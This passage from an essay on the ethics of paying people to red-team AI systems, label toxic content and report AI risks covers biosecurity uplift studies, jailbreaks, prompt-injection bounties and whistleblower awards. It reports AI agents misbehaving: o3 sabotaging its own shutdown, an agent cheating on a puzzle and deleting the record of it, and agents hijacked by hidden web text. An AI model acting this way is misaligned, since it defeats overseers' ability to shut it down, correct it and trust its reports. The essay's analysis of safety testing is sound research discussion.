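Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's Gemini conversations to be harmless and based on public information. But it also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests in the transcripts, which suggests it saw some reason to change how they respond. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act. She added that Anthropic refuses some harmless biology questions as a precaution.

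The Times showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the proposals "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon. The virologist Gustavo Palacios compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and reassemble it, but he too worried about people with experience.

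These opinions are closer than they look. Kuhn and Palacios both worried mainly about experts, and neither claimed that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. The companies replied that "someone" could not cause harm with the transcripts, but they did not specify whom they meant. A virologist needs much less detail than a philosophy student. To measure how much a chatbot helps either of them, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who don't.

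### How paid biological testing works

Relman was doing expert probing, in which a specialist talks to a model for hours and looks for worrying answers. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (Gaulkin, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this on a large scale before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. One tester, Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly using a version without the usual safety training. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin. OpenAI's testers concluded that the main danger was how quickly GPT-4 could collect public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert.

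Relman was far more alarmed than Kahn, but he tested a chatbot more than two years later and knows much more about microbes. Probing is a good way to discover unexpected answers, but it can't measure uplift, because an expert who is horrified by an answer does not know what an attacker could have found with a search engine.

Planning exercises include that comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one run for the research organization RAND in the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three people pretended to be attackers, and each team wrote a plan for a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan, or up to 3,600 hours across all teams. The main comparison was between 12 teams working on four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two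 also had a chatbot. All the work took place on a protected network and used no classified information.

Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9. Since an attack needs both workable biology and workable operations, the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

One team's plan scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. The geometric mean of the two scores is 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88, so good logistics could not make up for very poor science.

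Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from the teams with chatbots averaged 3.30. Chance could easily produce a difference that size (p = 0.64), and the experts rated no plan satisfactory. With only 12 teams, however, the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so the chatbots could have improved the plans by about 0.8 points without the study detecting it.

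Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also didn't go through the group discussion in which the experts lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4, in which participants worked alone to find the information needed for one scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics disputed a statistical correction in OpenAI's analysis, without which the result would have been statistically significant. He also reported that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour.

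More recent tests on computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. About 90 percent of the novices gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

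Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI helps beginners with that work. The researchers recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked in a laboratory for four hours a day without technical guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

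The novices attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks were kept separate so that nobody was working toward anything dangerous. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 69 to 55 percent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the work, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

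The trial therefore cannot show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The results suggest that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models are much better now, so the result may not apply to them.

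Hong and colleagues paid the novices by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In *Humanities Research Fellow*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, advertised similar work for the summer of 2026 at $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Someone who attended all 40 sessions would earn $4,200 before the bonus. The rates in the 2025 trial may have been different.

Paying by the hour has a scientific advantage. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks this way, with nothing extra for correct answers, so that those assigned to work without AI would have little reason to use it secretly. But a person on a fixed wage may not try as hard as a real attacker would.

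An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, approved the laboratory trial. Participants gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. But under the main US rules, such boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, and those effects are what worry most people about this research. Hong and colleagues had a separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks of publishing and authorized publication. That board was not fully independent, because two of the study's funders each had a representative on it. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies support.

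### What are people objecting to?

The three tests from the start of this report help separate the objections to this work by changing the pay, the secrecy and the payer.

Critics seem to object to the work itself rather than to the pay. News reports mentioned the salaries prominently, but none of the critics they quoted said the pay was too high or too low, or that nobody should accept money for such work. If a retired chemist offered to do Anthropic's job for nothing, people who thought of Skynet when they saw the advertisement would hardly feel better, and some might wonder why anyone would volunteer. Pay also varied widely, with Anthropic's salary coming to roughly $120 to $140 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, about five times what Active Site offered its novices.

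The Times article contains a rough version of the same test. Its reporters used a standard jailbreak to get an answer from ChatGPT about the virus from Esvelt's White House demonstration. No AI company had hired them. The answer was as worrying as the ones paid testers had found, because the worry was about what people could learn from the model.

Critics who fear that hardening will teach models about weapons are worried about harm to third parties, and they would have no complaint if guaranteed secrecy kept the information from ever getting into a model or out of one. Other critics would be unhappier, because perfect secrecy would have kept Relman from speaking to the Times at all. His confidentiality agreement already prevents the public from learning which company's safeguards he found inadequate.

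Changing who pays matters more here than it did for jailbreak bounties, partly because there is a real example. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, according to Anthropic. The agency then gave the company a list of warning signs to help it distinguish conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. A critic who accepts this arrangement but not Anthropic's own chemist is objecting to the lack of public oversight. One country's agency won't satisfy critics who insist on a treaty, although it is still an improvement on a company supervising itself.

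In a related objection, Walsh warned in 2024 that tests would create a perceived conflict of interest if AI companies paid for them and then used the results to influence policy. He saw no easy solution, since independent researchers often can't get access to unreleased models. The government also struggles to compete for staff. At the time, the lowest base salary for some safety jobs at OpenAI was above the top of the general federal pay scale.

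Public funding for biological testing in the United States has since become harder to find. The New York Times reported that several of the government's top biosecurity experts left in 2025 without being replaced, and that federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half. The White House replied that it still had staff working on the subject. But the government would have to rebuild some of its expertise before it could take over this testing.

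The complaint about oversight also applies when a company does the job well. Anthropic said it had blocked the scientists behind the five worrying biology cases it disclosed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The March advertisement described this kind of monitoring. Gounder objected that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails. She would presumably want Anthropic to keep its experts and be legally required to have them.

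None of these changes would reassure someone who is alarmed that the model exists. One way to identify that objection is to imagine the same model without the job. If Anthropic had never advertised for a chemical weapons expert, people on X would not have joked about it in March, but Claude would have been just as capable in chemistry, with one fewer person working on its safeguards. People who would have felt better in that situation object to the model, and they reacted to the advertisement because it was bad news about AI.

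This probably accounts for most of the reaction to the advertisements. The demand for public oversight comes second, and it is the more useful complaint because somebody could act on it. The fear of putting weapons knowledge near a model is narrower and depends on how the company does the work. Payment plays little part in the reaction. Some people who recoiled in March may have felt that no decent company employs a chemical weapons specialist for any purpose. That would be an objection to the act itself, but it is hard to tell from jokes about Skynet whether anyone holds that view on reflection.

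### Does testing spread dangerous knowledge?

The fear that testing spreads the dangerous knowledge it is meant to contain deserves a more careful response than the companies gave in March. A dangerous answer might teach the tester something, be used to train a model, or reach everyone else if someone publishes it.

The danger from testers depends on who they are. Relman already knew a good deal about microbes before he tested the chatbot. The Boston novices did learn laboratory skills, and Active Site has continued to recruit people like them, including for another eight-week round (*Research Protocol Technician*) that began in September 2026. But many biology students learn the same skills every year, and the tasks in the trial did not lead to anything dangerous.

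Training is harder to judge from outside. A company that wants to catch questions about chemical weapons needs examples of such questions, and someone has to write or collect them. The company can use them to train a separate classifier and keep them out of the model itself. The nuclear agency's approach reduces the exposure further, because the agency shared carefully chosen warning signs and could keep the rest of its knowledge to itself. When a company hires its own weapons expert, it has that knowledge in-house, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of how it is used.

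Researchers and journalists have tried to limit what they publish. The Times withheld the name of Relman's microbe and other specifics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that announcing how much AI helps novices could attract people with bad intentions, but argued that hiding the result would leave governments unprepared. They reported overall scores and left out operational details. Mouton and colleagues similarly defended their exercise, arguing that refusing to study an alarming possibility could give an advantage to people who do study it.

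The main reply to the objection is that private testing shows dangerous material to a few people who have agreed to keep it confidential, while releasing an untested model offers it to anyone who asks. When Relman saw the plan on his laptop, the chatbot had not yet been released, and the company could still change it. Without the test, the first person to see it might have been a customer.

That reply depends on the company fixing what the testers find, and the record is mixed. Relman thought his company's changes were inadequate, and the reporters' standard jailbreak worked on ChatGPT nearly three years after the White House demonstration. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about it, Claude refused but suggested continuing the conversation with an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford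 said the switch was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information.

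## Is it exploitation to pay people to draw out disturbing material?

David Relman could close his laptop and go for a walk after one chilling evening with a chatbot. The workers in Kenya who read violent and sexual text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 worked nine-hour shifts. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine, reported that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. People who object to this kind of deal mainly worry about what it does to the worker.

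### The Kenyan labelers

To build a classifier that could recognize hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, OpenAI needed examples that people had labeled. It sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi, under three contracts worth about $200,000. Around three dozen people labeled them, and OpenAI built the resulting detector into ChatGPT as a safeguard. The workers weren't red-teamers, because they read existing text and didn't have to provoke a model into writing it.

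All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. "That was torture," he said. Three said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages a shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The workers called the counseling rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health.

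Four interviews can't show how many of the three dozen suffered this way. The pay is better documented, because Perrigo also saw payslips and internal documents. Junior labelers earned a basic $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this fee also covered buildings, benefits and team leaders, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. In Kenya, The Star's *Kenyans paid $2 per hour to make ChatGPT less toxic* (2023) said the pay and conditions "are considered exploitative".

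In February 2022 Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers told the labelers that the company didn't want to expose them to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one labeler recalled. Most moved to lower-paid work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

Workers have since organized to improve the job. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had done this sort of work for ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok voted in Nairobi to form a union, and that July former labelers on the OpenAI project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment. The main court cases have concerned Facebook. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenyan courts.

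### What red-teaming does to people

Unlike the Kenyan labelers, red-teamers help create the disturbing material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025). A tester imagines what a malicious person would want, plays that person, coaxes a harmful answer from the model, documents it and starts again. The paper warns of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people commit, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

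Being vile to a chatbot might harm the tester, even if it hurts nobody else. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed stress, though less of it. The experiment makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't show that testers suffer lasting injury.

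Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They rely partly on earlier interviews in which red-teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt, and they acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Both accounts could be true, since the work can range from an afternoon spent on insults to months of role-playing as an abuser.

In a newer study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) assessed people before and after the work. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities, which many Koreans look down on. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to get chatbots to produce prejudice against people like themselves. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

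Their distress rose sharply, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's d = 1.08). Negative emotions rose by a similar amount (d = 1.00). Participants also became more conscious of stigma (d = 0.71), and their esteem for their own group fell (d = 0.47), though the fall was only just statistically significant. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, whose reactions included a pounding heart and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

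But 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many felt they were protecting others from the same prejudice. A critic who wanted to ban the work for these people's sake would have to explain why their enthusiasm should count for so little.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group doing an equally tiring but harmless task, and they took the second measurements immediately afterward, so the distress may have faded by the evening. No participant later reported that it had lasted. On the other hand, the researchers had turned away seven applicants with symptoms of past trauma, and nobody did the job for more than an hour. The participants were also attacking their own group's image, and a chemist testing for weapons advice may react differently.

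Evidence on long-term harm comes mostly from content moderators, who remove abusive posts from websites. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed moderators with established psychological scales and, in its American sample, clinical interviews. It concludes that the work may put some people at greater risk of mental illness, but not that it causes mental illness, and it raises the same concern about red-teaming. There is still little direct research on red-teamers. *Organization Matters* (2025), which asked them how their employers protect their mental health, had 15 people in its formal study.

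### Too little pay, or too much?

People who call the Kenyan wages exploitative mean that OpenAI and Sama took advantage of workers with few alternatives. The workers presumably preferred the job to their other options, but on this view the companies kept too much of the benefit. Higher pay would have addressed this complaint for little money. Three dozen junior labelers at $240 a month each cost around $8,600 a month, so doubling their pay would have added about the same amount. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a $29 billion valuation.

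The opposite complaint is that high pay tempts people to accept harm against their better judgment, a fear shared by the "ethicists" in the vaccine survey and the ethics committees overseeing challenge trials. A made-up example shows why raising pay doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Grace could earn $170 a month elsewhere. It would take $150 a month to make up for the harm she will suffer from reading disturbing text, but she expects it to take only $50. She will accept any wage above $220, but the job leaves her worse off if it pays less than $320. If she accepts $240, she ends up the equivalent of $80 a month worse off than in the other job.

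Raising the wage to $400 rescues Grace, who now comes out $80 ahead. But it also attracts Daniel, who has the same alternative and turned the job down at $240. He expects harm worth $200 a month and will actually suffer harm worth $400. He accepts, because $400 is more than the $370 he thinks he needs, and ends up $170 worse off. The raise ended the exploitation of one worker by paying her properly, and tempted another into a job that he should have refused. (The example also assumes that money can make up for the harm. For someone with recurring visions, perhaps no wage can.)

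Better information and an easy way to stop would help Daniel more than raising or lowering his wage. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the offensive content and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. One participant stopped ten minutes before the end. At Sama, workers who left the explicit work seem to have lost the $70 bonus, about 29 percent of a junior labeler's monthly pay. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's understanding that workers could opt out without penalty.

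Ending payment would not protect testers from mental harm either. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and crowdsourced testers get only as much psychological support as the organizers choose to provide. An unpaid tester can have the same nightmares as a paid one, so the worry about mental harm is an objection to the work itself, or at least to the conditions in which people do it. Only the complaints about exploitation and temptation are objections to the payment.

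### When the test itself is illegal

Shortly before Sama canceled the contracts, it started collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document showed that some carried OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Higher pay for Sama's staff would not have made it legal to collect images of child sexual abuse.

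In Britain it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse imagery even when AI generated it, as the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. The ban also covers images of children who do not exist. A tester who gets an image model to produce this material may therefore have committed an offence, whether or not anyone paid her. By contrast, a tester who defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards can report the method and collect $50,000.

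The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) described the risk that testers would break the law by creating criminal images inadvertently. The foundation is a British charity that has worked against such imagery for three decades. A Home Office minister, Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", and so couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most of them had to fall back on "indirect and imperfect methods". (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

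The ban has reasons beyond distaste. The government says that offenders often generate images of real children, use the images for grooming and blackmail, and make abuse seem normal. But if a tester produced one image of an imaginary child on a locked computer, recorded that the safeguard had failed, and deleted it, none of those harms would follow. Many people would still recoil, and that reaction is close to repugnance in the strict sense. The strict rule also has a practical justification, because an open exception for testing would give every offender an excuse.

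### Permission to test

On November 12, 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a way around the problem, which was to let ministers authorize chosen AI developers and charities to test models. The bill already had a narrower power to permit testing for abuse images, and the new version added advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. The government also promised a group of experts to help prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing, so it took the harm to testers seriously.

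The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026, and the testing power came into force two months later. That power protects nobody until ministers make regulations creating the legal defence and both Houses of Parliament approve them, under the procedure set out in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. AISI expects ministers to authorize only a few organizations, under conditions that it and the Home Office would design with outside experts.

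The Act does not distinguish between paid and unpaid testers. A volunteer would still need authorization to have a defence under it, and an authorized company could pay its staff any amount. The only payments the testing power mentions are fees, which the regulations may impose to cover the government's costs. The regulations may also make it a crime to break the conditions of an authorization.

Authorization answers the objection to the act by limiting who may do it, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Changing the size of a bounty would not, because the act would still be an offence, and a larger prize would increase the temptation to commit it. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever create such an image will still object to authorized testing, but the foundation and the government evidently think that a few controlled tests are better than leaving offenders to discover which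 models will comply.

In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has proposed a similar legal safe harbor. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes her idea, which would let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced sexualized images of people without their consent. Newser quoted her comparison with computer security, where the Justice Department moved to protect "good-faith" researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. Pfefferkorn was asking Congress to hold hearings after Britain had already introduced its amendment.

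Legal permission to test doesn't make a reluctant company look for problems. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the UK change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The Act's testing power only lets ministers give permission, so a developer that doesn't want to test its model does not have to apply.

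## Do people object to rewarding reports of dangerous AI behaviour?

If a company doesn't look for problems in its models, or finds them and keeps quiet, someone else has to report them. This may be an outsider who catches an AI agent misbehaving or an employee who has seen it happen inside the company. As with jailbreak bounties, hardly anyone seems to mind paying outsiders, but paying employees revives an old dislike of informers. This is the clearest case so far of people objecting to the payment rather than to the report, because they usually admire the same report when an employee makes it unpaid.

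### Paying outsiders

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that could cause harm but aren't security flaws in the usual sense. This partly reversed its earlier approach. When the company launched its first bug bounty, it asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form because investigating them takes so much specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

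The new scheme mostly covers AI agents, which browse the web, send messages or run code on a user's behalf. A report qualifies if it shows that an attacker's text can reliably hijack someone's agent and make it leak private data or do something harmful. OpenAI will also pay for reports that one of its agents does something forbidden on the company's own website at scale, or takes some other action that could plausibly cause material harm. Ways to extract company secrets from a model or get around account controls also qualify. Jailbreaks do not, although OpenAI pays separately for biological ones.

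The top reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for fixing it. OpenAI has discretion over what it pays, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying its goal is "to reward for bug fixes". Someone who shows that an agent behaves alarmingly but doesn't know how to fix the problem may therefore get nothing.

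Reports of hijacking must also show that the behavior happens at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this threshold far too high. Suppose that text hidden on a web page hijacks an agent 5 percent of the time. If 1,000 people send their agents to that page, about 50 will be hijacked, but the flaw would be far below the threshold. A tester would need about 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

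The 50 percent rule makes sense for a company that wants to confirm a flaw quickly and check that a repair has worked, but it would exclude a lot of worrying behavior if OpenAI applied it to everything. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow it. OpenAI states the 50 percent figure only for hijacking and data leaks. Under its general rules, it accepts less reliable problems if the impact is high and the researcher can prove the result wasn't a fluke.

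The scheme has paid out very little. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two rewards averaging $500 in the first few days, while OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws. By the time the Effective Altruism Forum essay appeared, the safety scheme had paid six rewards, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The essay's most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggested that too few people might know about the scheme, or that the company might be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish its decisions.

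Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, offered prizes from August 5 to September 9, 2025, for cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It wanted examples that would catch the public's attention. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 entries and nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The prizes totaled $3,750, or less than $13 per entry.

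Entrants packaged each scenario in an isolated software environment so Palisade could rerun it. Palisade tried every scenario on an agent built on o3, used another AI model to search the logs for real misbehavior, then had people review the entries and choose the winners. The first of its eight criteria was "viral potential". Others included a threat that was easy for non-experts to grasp, real harm, and misbehavior that arose without contrived instructions.

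A shareable story doesn't always show spontaneous misbehavior. The top prize went to a fairly spontaneous case, in which an agent that was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then deleted the file recording that it had cheated. In one of the $500 winners, a scripted agent pleaded with another agent until it agreed to a release. That makes a better story than the puzzle, but it is weaker evidence of what agents do without pressure.

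Turtayev and colleagues acknowledged that entrants could keep refining a scenario until it passed, which is different from finding misbehavior in ordinary use. They also did not test how much each result depended on the exact wording. But they marked the suggestive phrases in the winning entries and put the submissions online, so readers can check them, which they can't do with OpenAI's six.

Neither scheme seems to have provoked a moral protest. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* described OpenAI's terms in much the same neutral tone as the coverage of its jailbreak bounties. An outsider who reports a fault to OpenAI betrays nobody, because she owes the company no loyalty and it asked for the report, whereas an employee who goes to the government has colleagues and a contract, and her employer usually hasn't asked her to report.

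### How American whistleblower awards work

The best-known awards come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Under a 2010 law, a person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The whistleblower gets nothing if the SEC never acts on the tip, even if the tip was accurate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission runs a similar program.

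An older law, the False Claims Act, lets people sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. They typically keep 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC program collected more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker want a similar office for AI, so they studied what makes people come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic articles.

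At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and about four-fifths of those were executives or mid-level employees. At least 26 of the 30 (87 percent) had a moral motive, and the motives of the other four were unclear. Eight (27 percent) had a financial motive, and at least a third bore a grudge. Many had several motives. Beri and Baker found only one person who might have acted purely for money, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

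At least 17 of the whistleblowers (57 percent) suffered retaliation, and the record is unclear for another three, so the share could be as high as 67 percent. At least eight were harassed, at least six were unjustly fired, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Before reporting, at least 43 percent had feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

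The 27 percent figure is a poor guide to what money could achieve. Only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that might have paid them, so a reward could hardly have motivated the rest. Beri and Baker therefore still recommend awards, and think AI whistleblowers may need more than the usual 10 to 30 percent because they could be giving up very lucrative careers.

The 87 percent figure is also weak because its sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker compared each whistleblower's story with what other people reported, but that can't correct for who gets onto the lists. The lists over-represent people who succeeded and whose stories made good news, and are unlikely to include someone who quietly collected an SEC award under a lawyer's protection. Only 13 percent of the sample sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to this bias. The sample also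 leaves out people who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing, so it can't show why the whistleblowers spoke up. It is small enough that, even if the lists were representative, the true share with a moral motive could be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

Beri and Baker cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had filed False Claims Act suits and could hope for large payments. The whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People have obvious reasons to describe themselves that way, but the study at least shows that someone can pursue an award and still think of the report as a moral act.

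### The case against paying informers

The charge of *greed* is partly about character. A report that a model is dangerous is no less true because the person who sent it wanted money. Greed becomes a practical problem when it changes what they do. Someone promised a share of the penalty may be tempted to wait, since wrongdoing that goes on longer usually brings a larger fine. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the problem, but few of them could have profited from delay. Most people probably still won't wait, because the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay and a colleague who reports first may take the money instead.

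Critics also expect money to attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is a bad measure of the tips' honesty because two people together sent more than 14,000 of them, awards usually concern tips from earlier years, and a truthful report earns nothing if the penalty is below $1 million.

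A liar also has little to gain, because an award requires an investigation that ends in a penalty. Beri and Baker argue that what matters is how often false reports succeed. If regulators punished companies on the strength of false tips, companies would have less reason to obey the law, since they might be fined either way. Sorting the tips still takes a lot of staff time. Critics of the SEC program say that it has only 30 to 50 staff, which would mean 500 to 830 tips a year for each. An AI office could face the same problem as the volunteers behind curl, who stopped paying for reports of software flaws when bad reports took up too much of their time.

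The worry about *distrust at work* is that employees will spy on one another and take problems to the government when they could have told a manager. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers made their first report inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside. Most of them had no prospect of an award, so they went outside for some other reason, perhaps because nobody inside had acted. The SEC's annual reports have suggested that around three-quarters or more of the insiders it rewarded had raised their concerns internally first. This eases the worry about employees bypassing managers, but it doesn't show whether colleagues became more guarded with each other, which may matter more in AI, where many researchers know one another socially.

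*Crowding out* would be the most damaging objection if it were true, because moral motives seem so common among whistleblowers. Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence on crowding out conflicts.

In one experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct. When people already felt bound to report the misconduct, offering money was sometimes unnecessary and could even reduce reporting. It helped more when they had no strong moral feelings about the case. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could report a manager who broke the law at the public's expense. Rewards substantially increased reporting and did not much weaken the influence of expected approval or disapproval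 from others.

Both results could be right. A regulator needs to know whether an award persuades more people to report than it puts off, as Roth argued about paying for kidneys. Suppose that 100 employees see something dangerous and 30 of them would report it for nothing. If an award puts off 5 of those 30 but persuades 15 of the other 70, reports rise to 40. The experiments are less informative about how large each group would be in an AI company, because the participants weren't risking their careers.

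An employee who finds the money offensive can also refuse it. In 2016 Eric Ben-Artzi, who had reported Deutsche Bank for hiding losses, turned down his share of an SEC award, worth about $8 million. He was angry that the bank's shareholders had paid the penalty while its executives kept their bonuses. He was objecting to who paid, not to rewards for reporting, and he had already made his report.

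### Britain's change of heart

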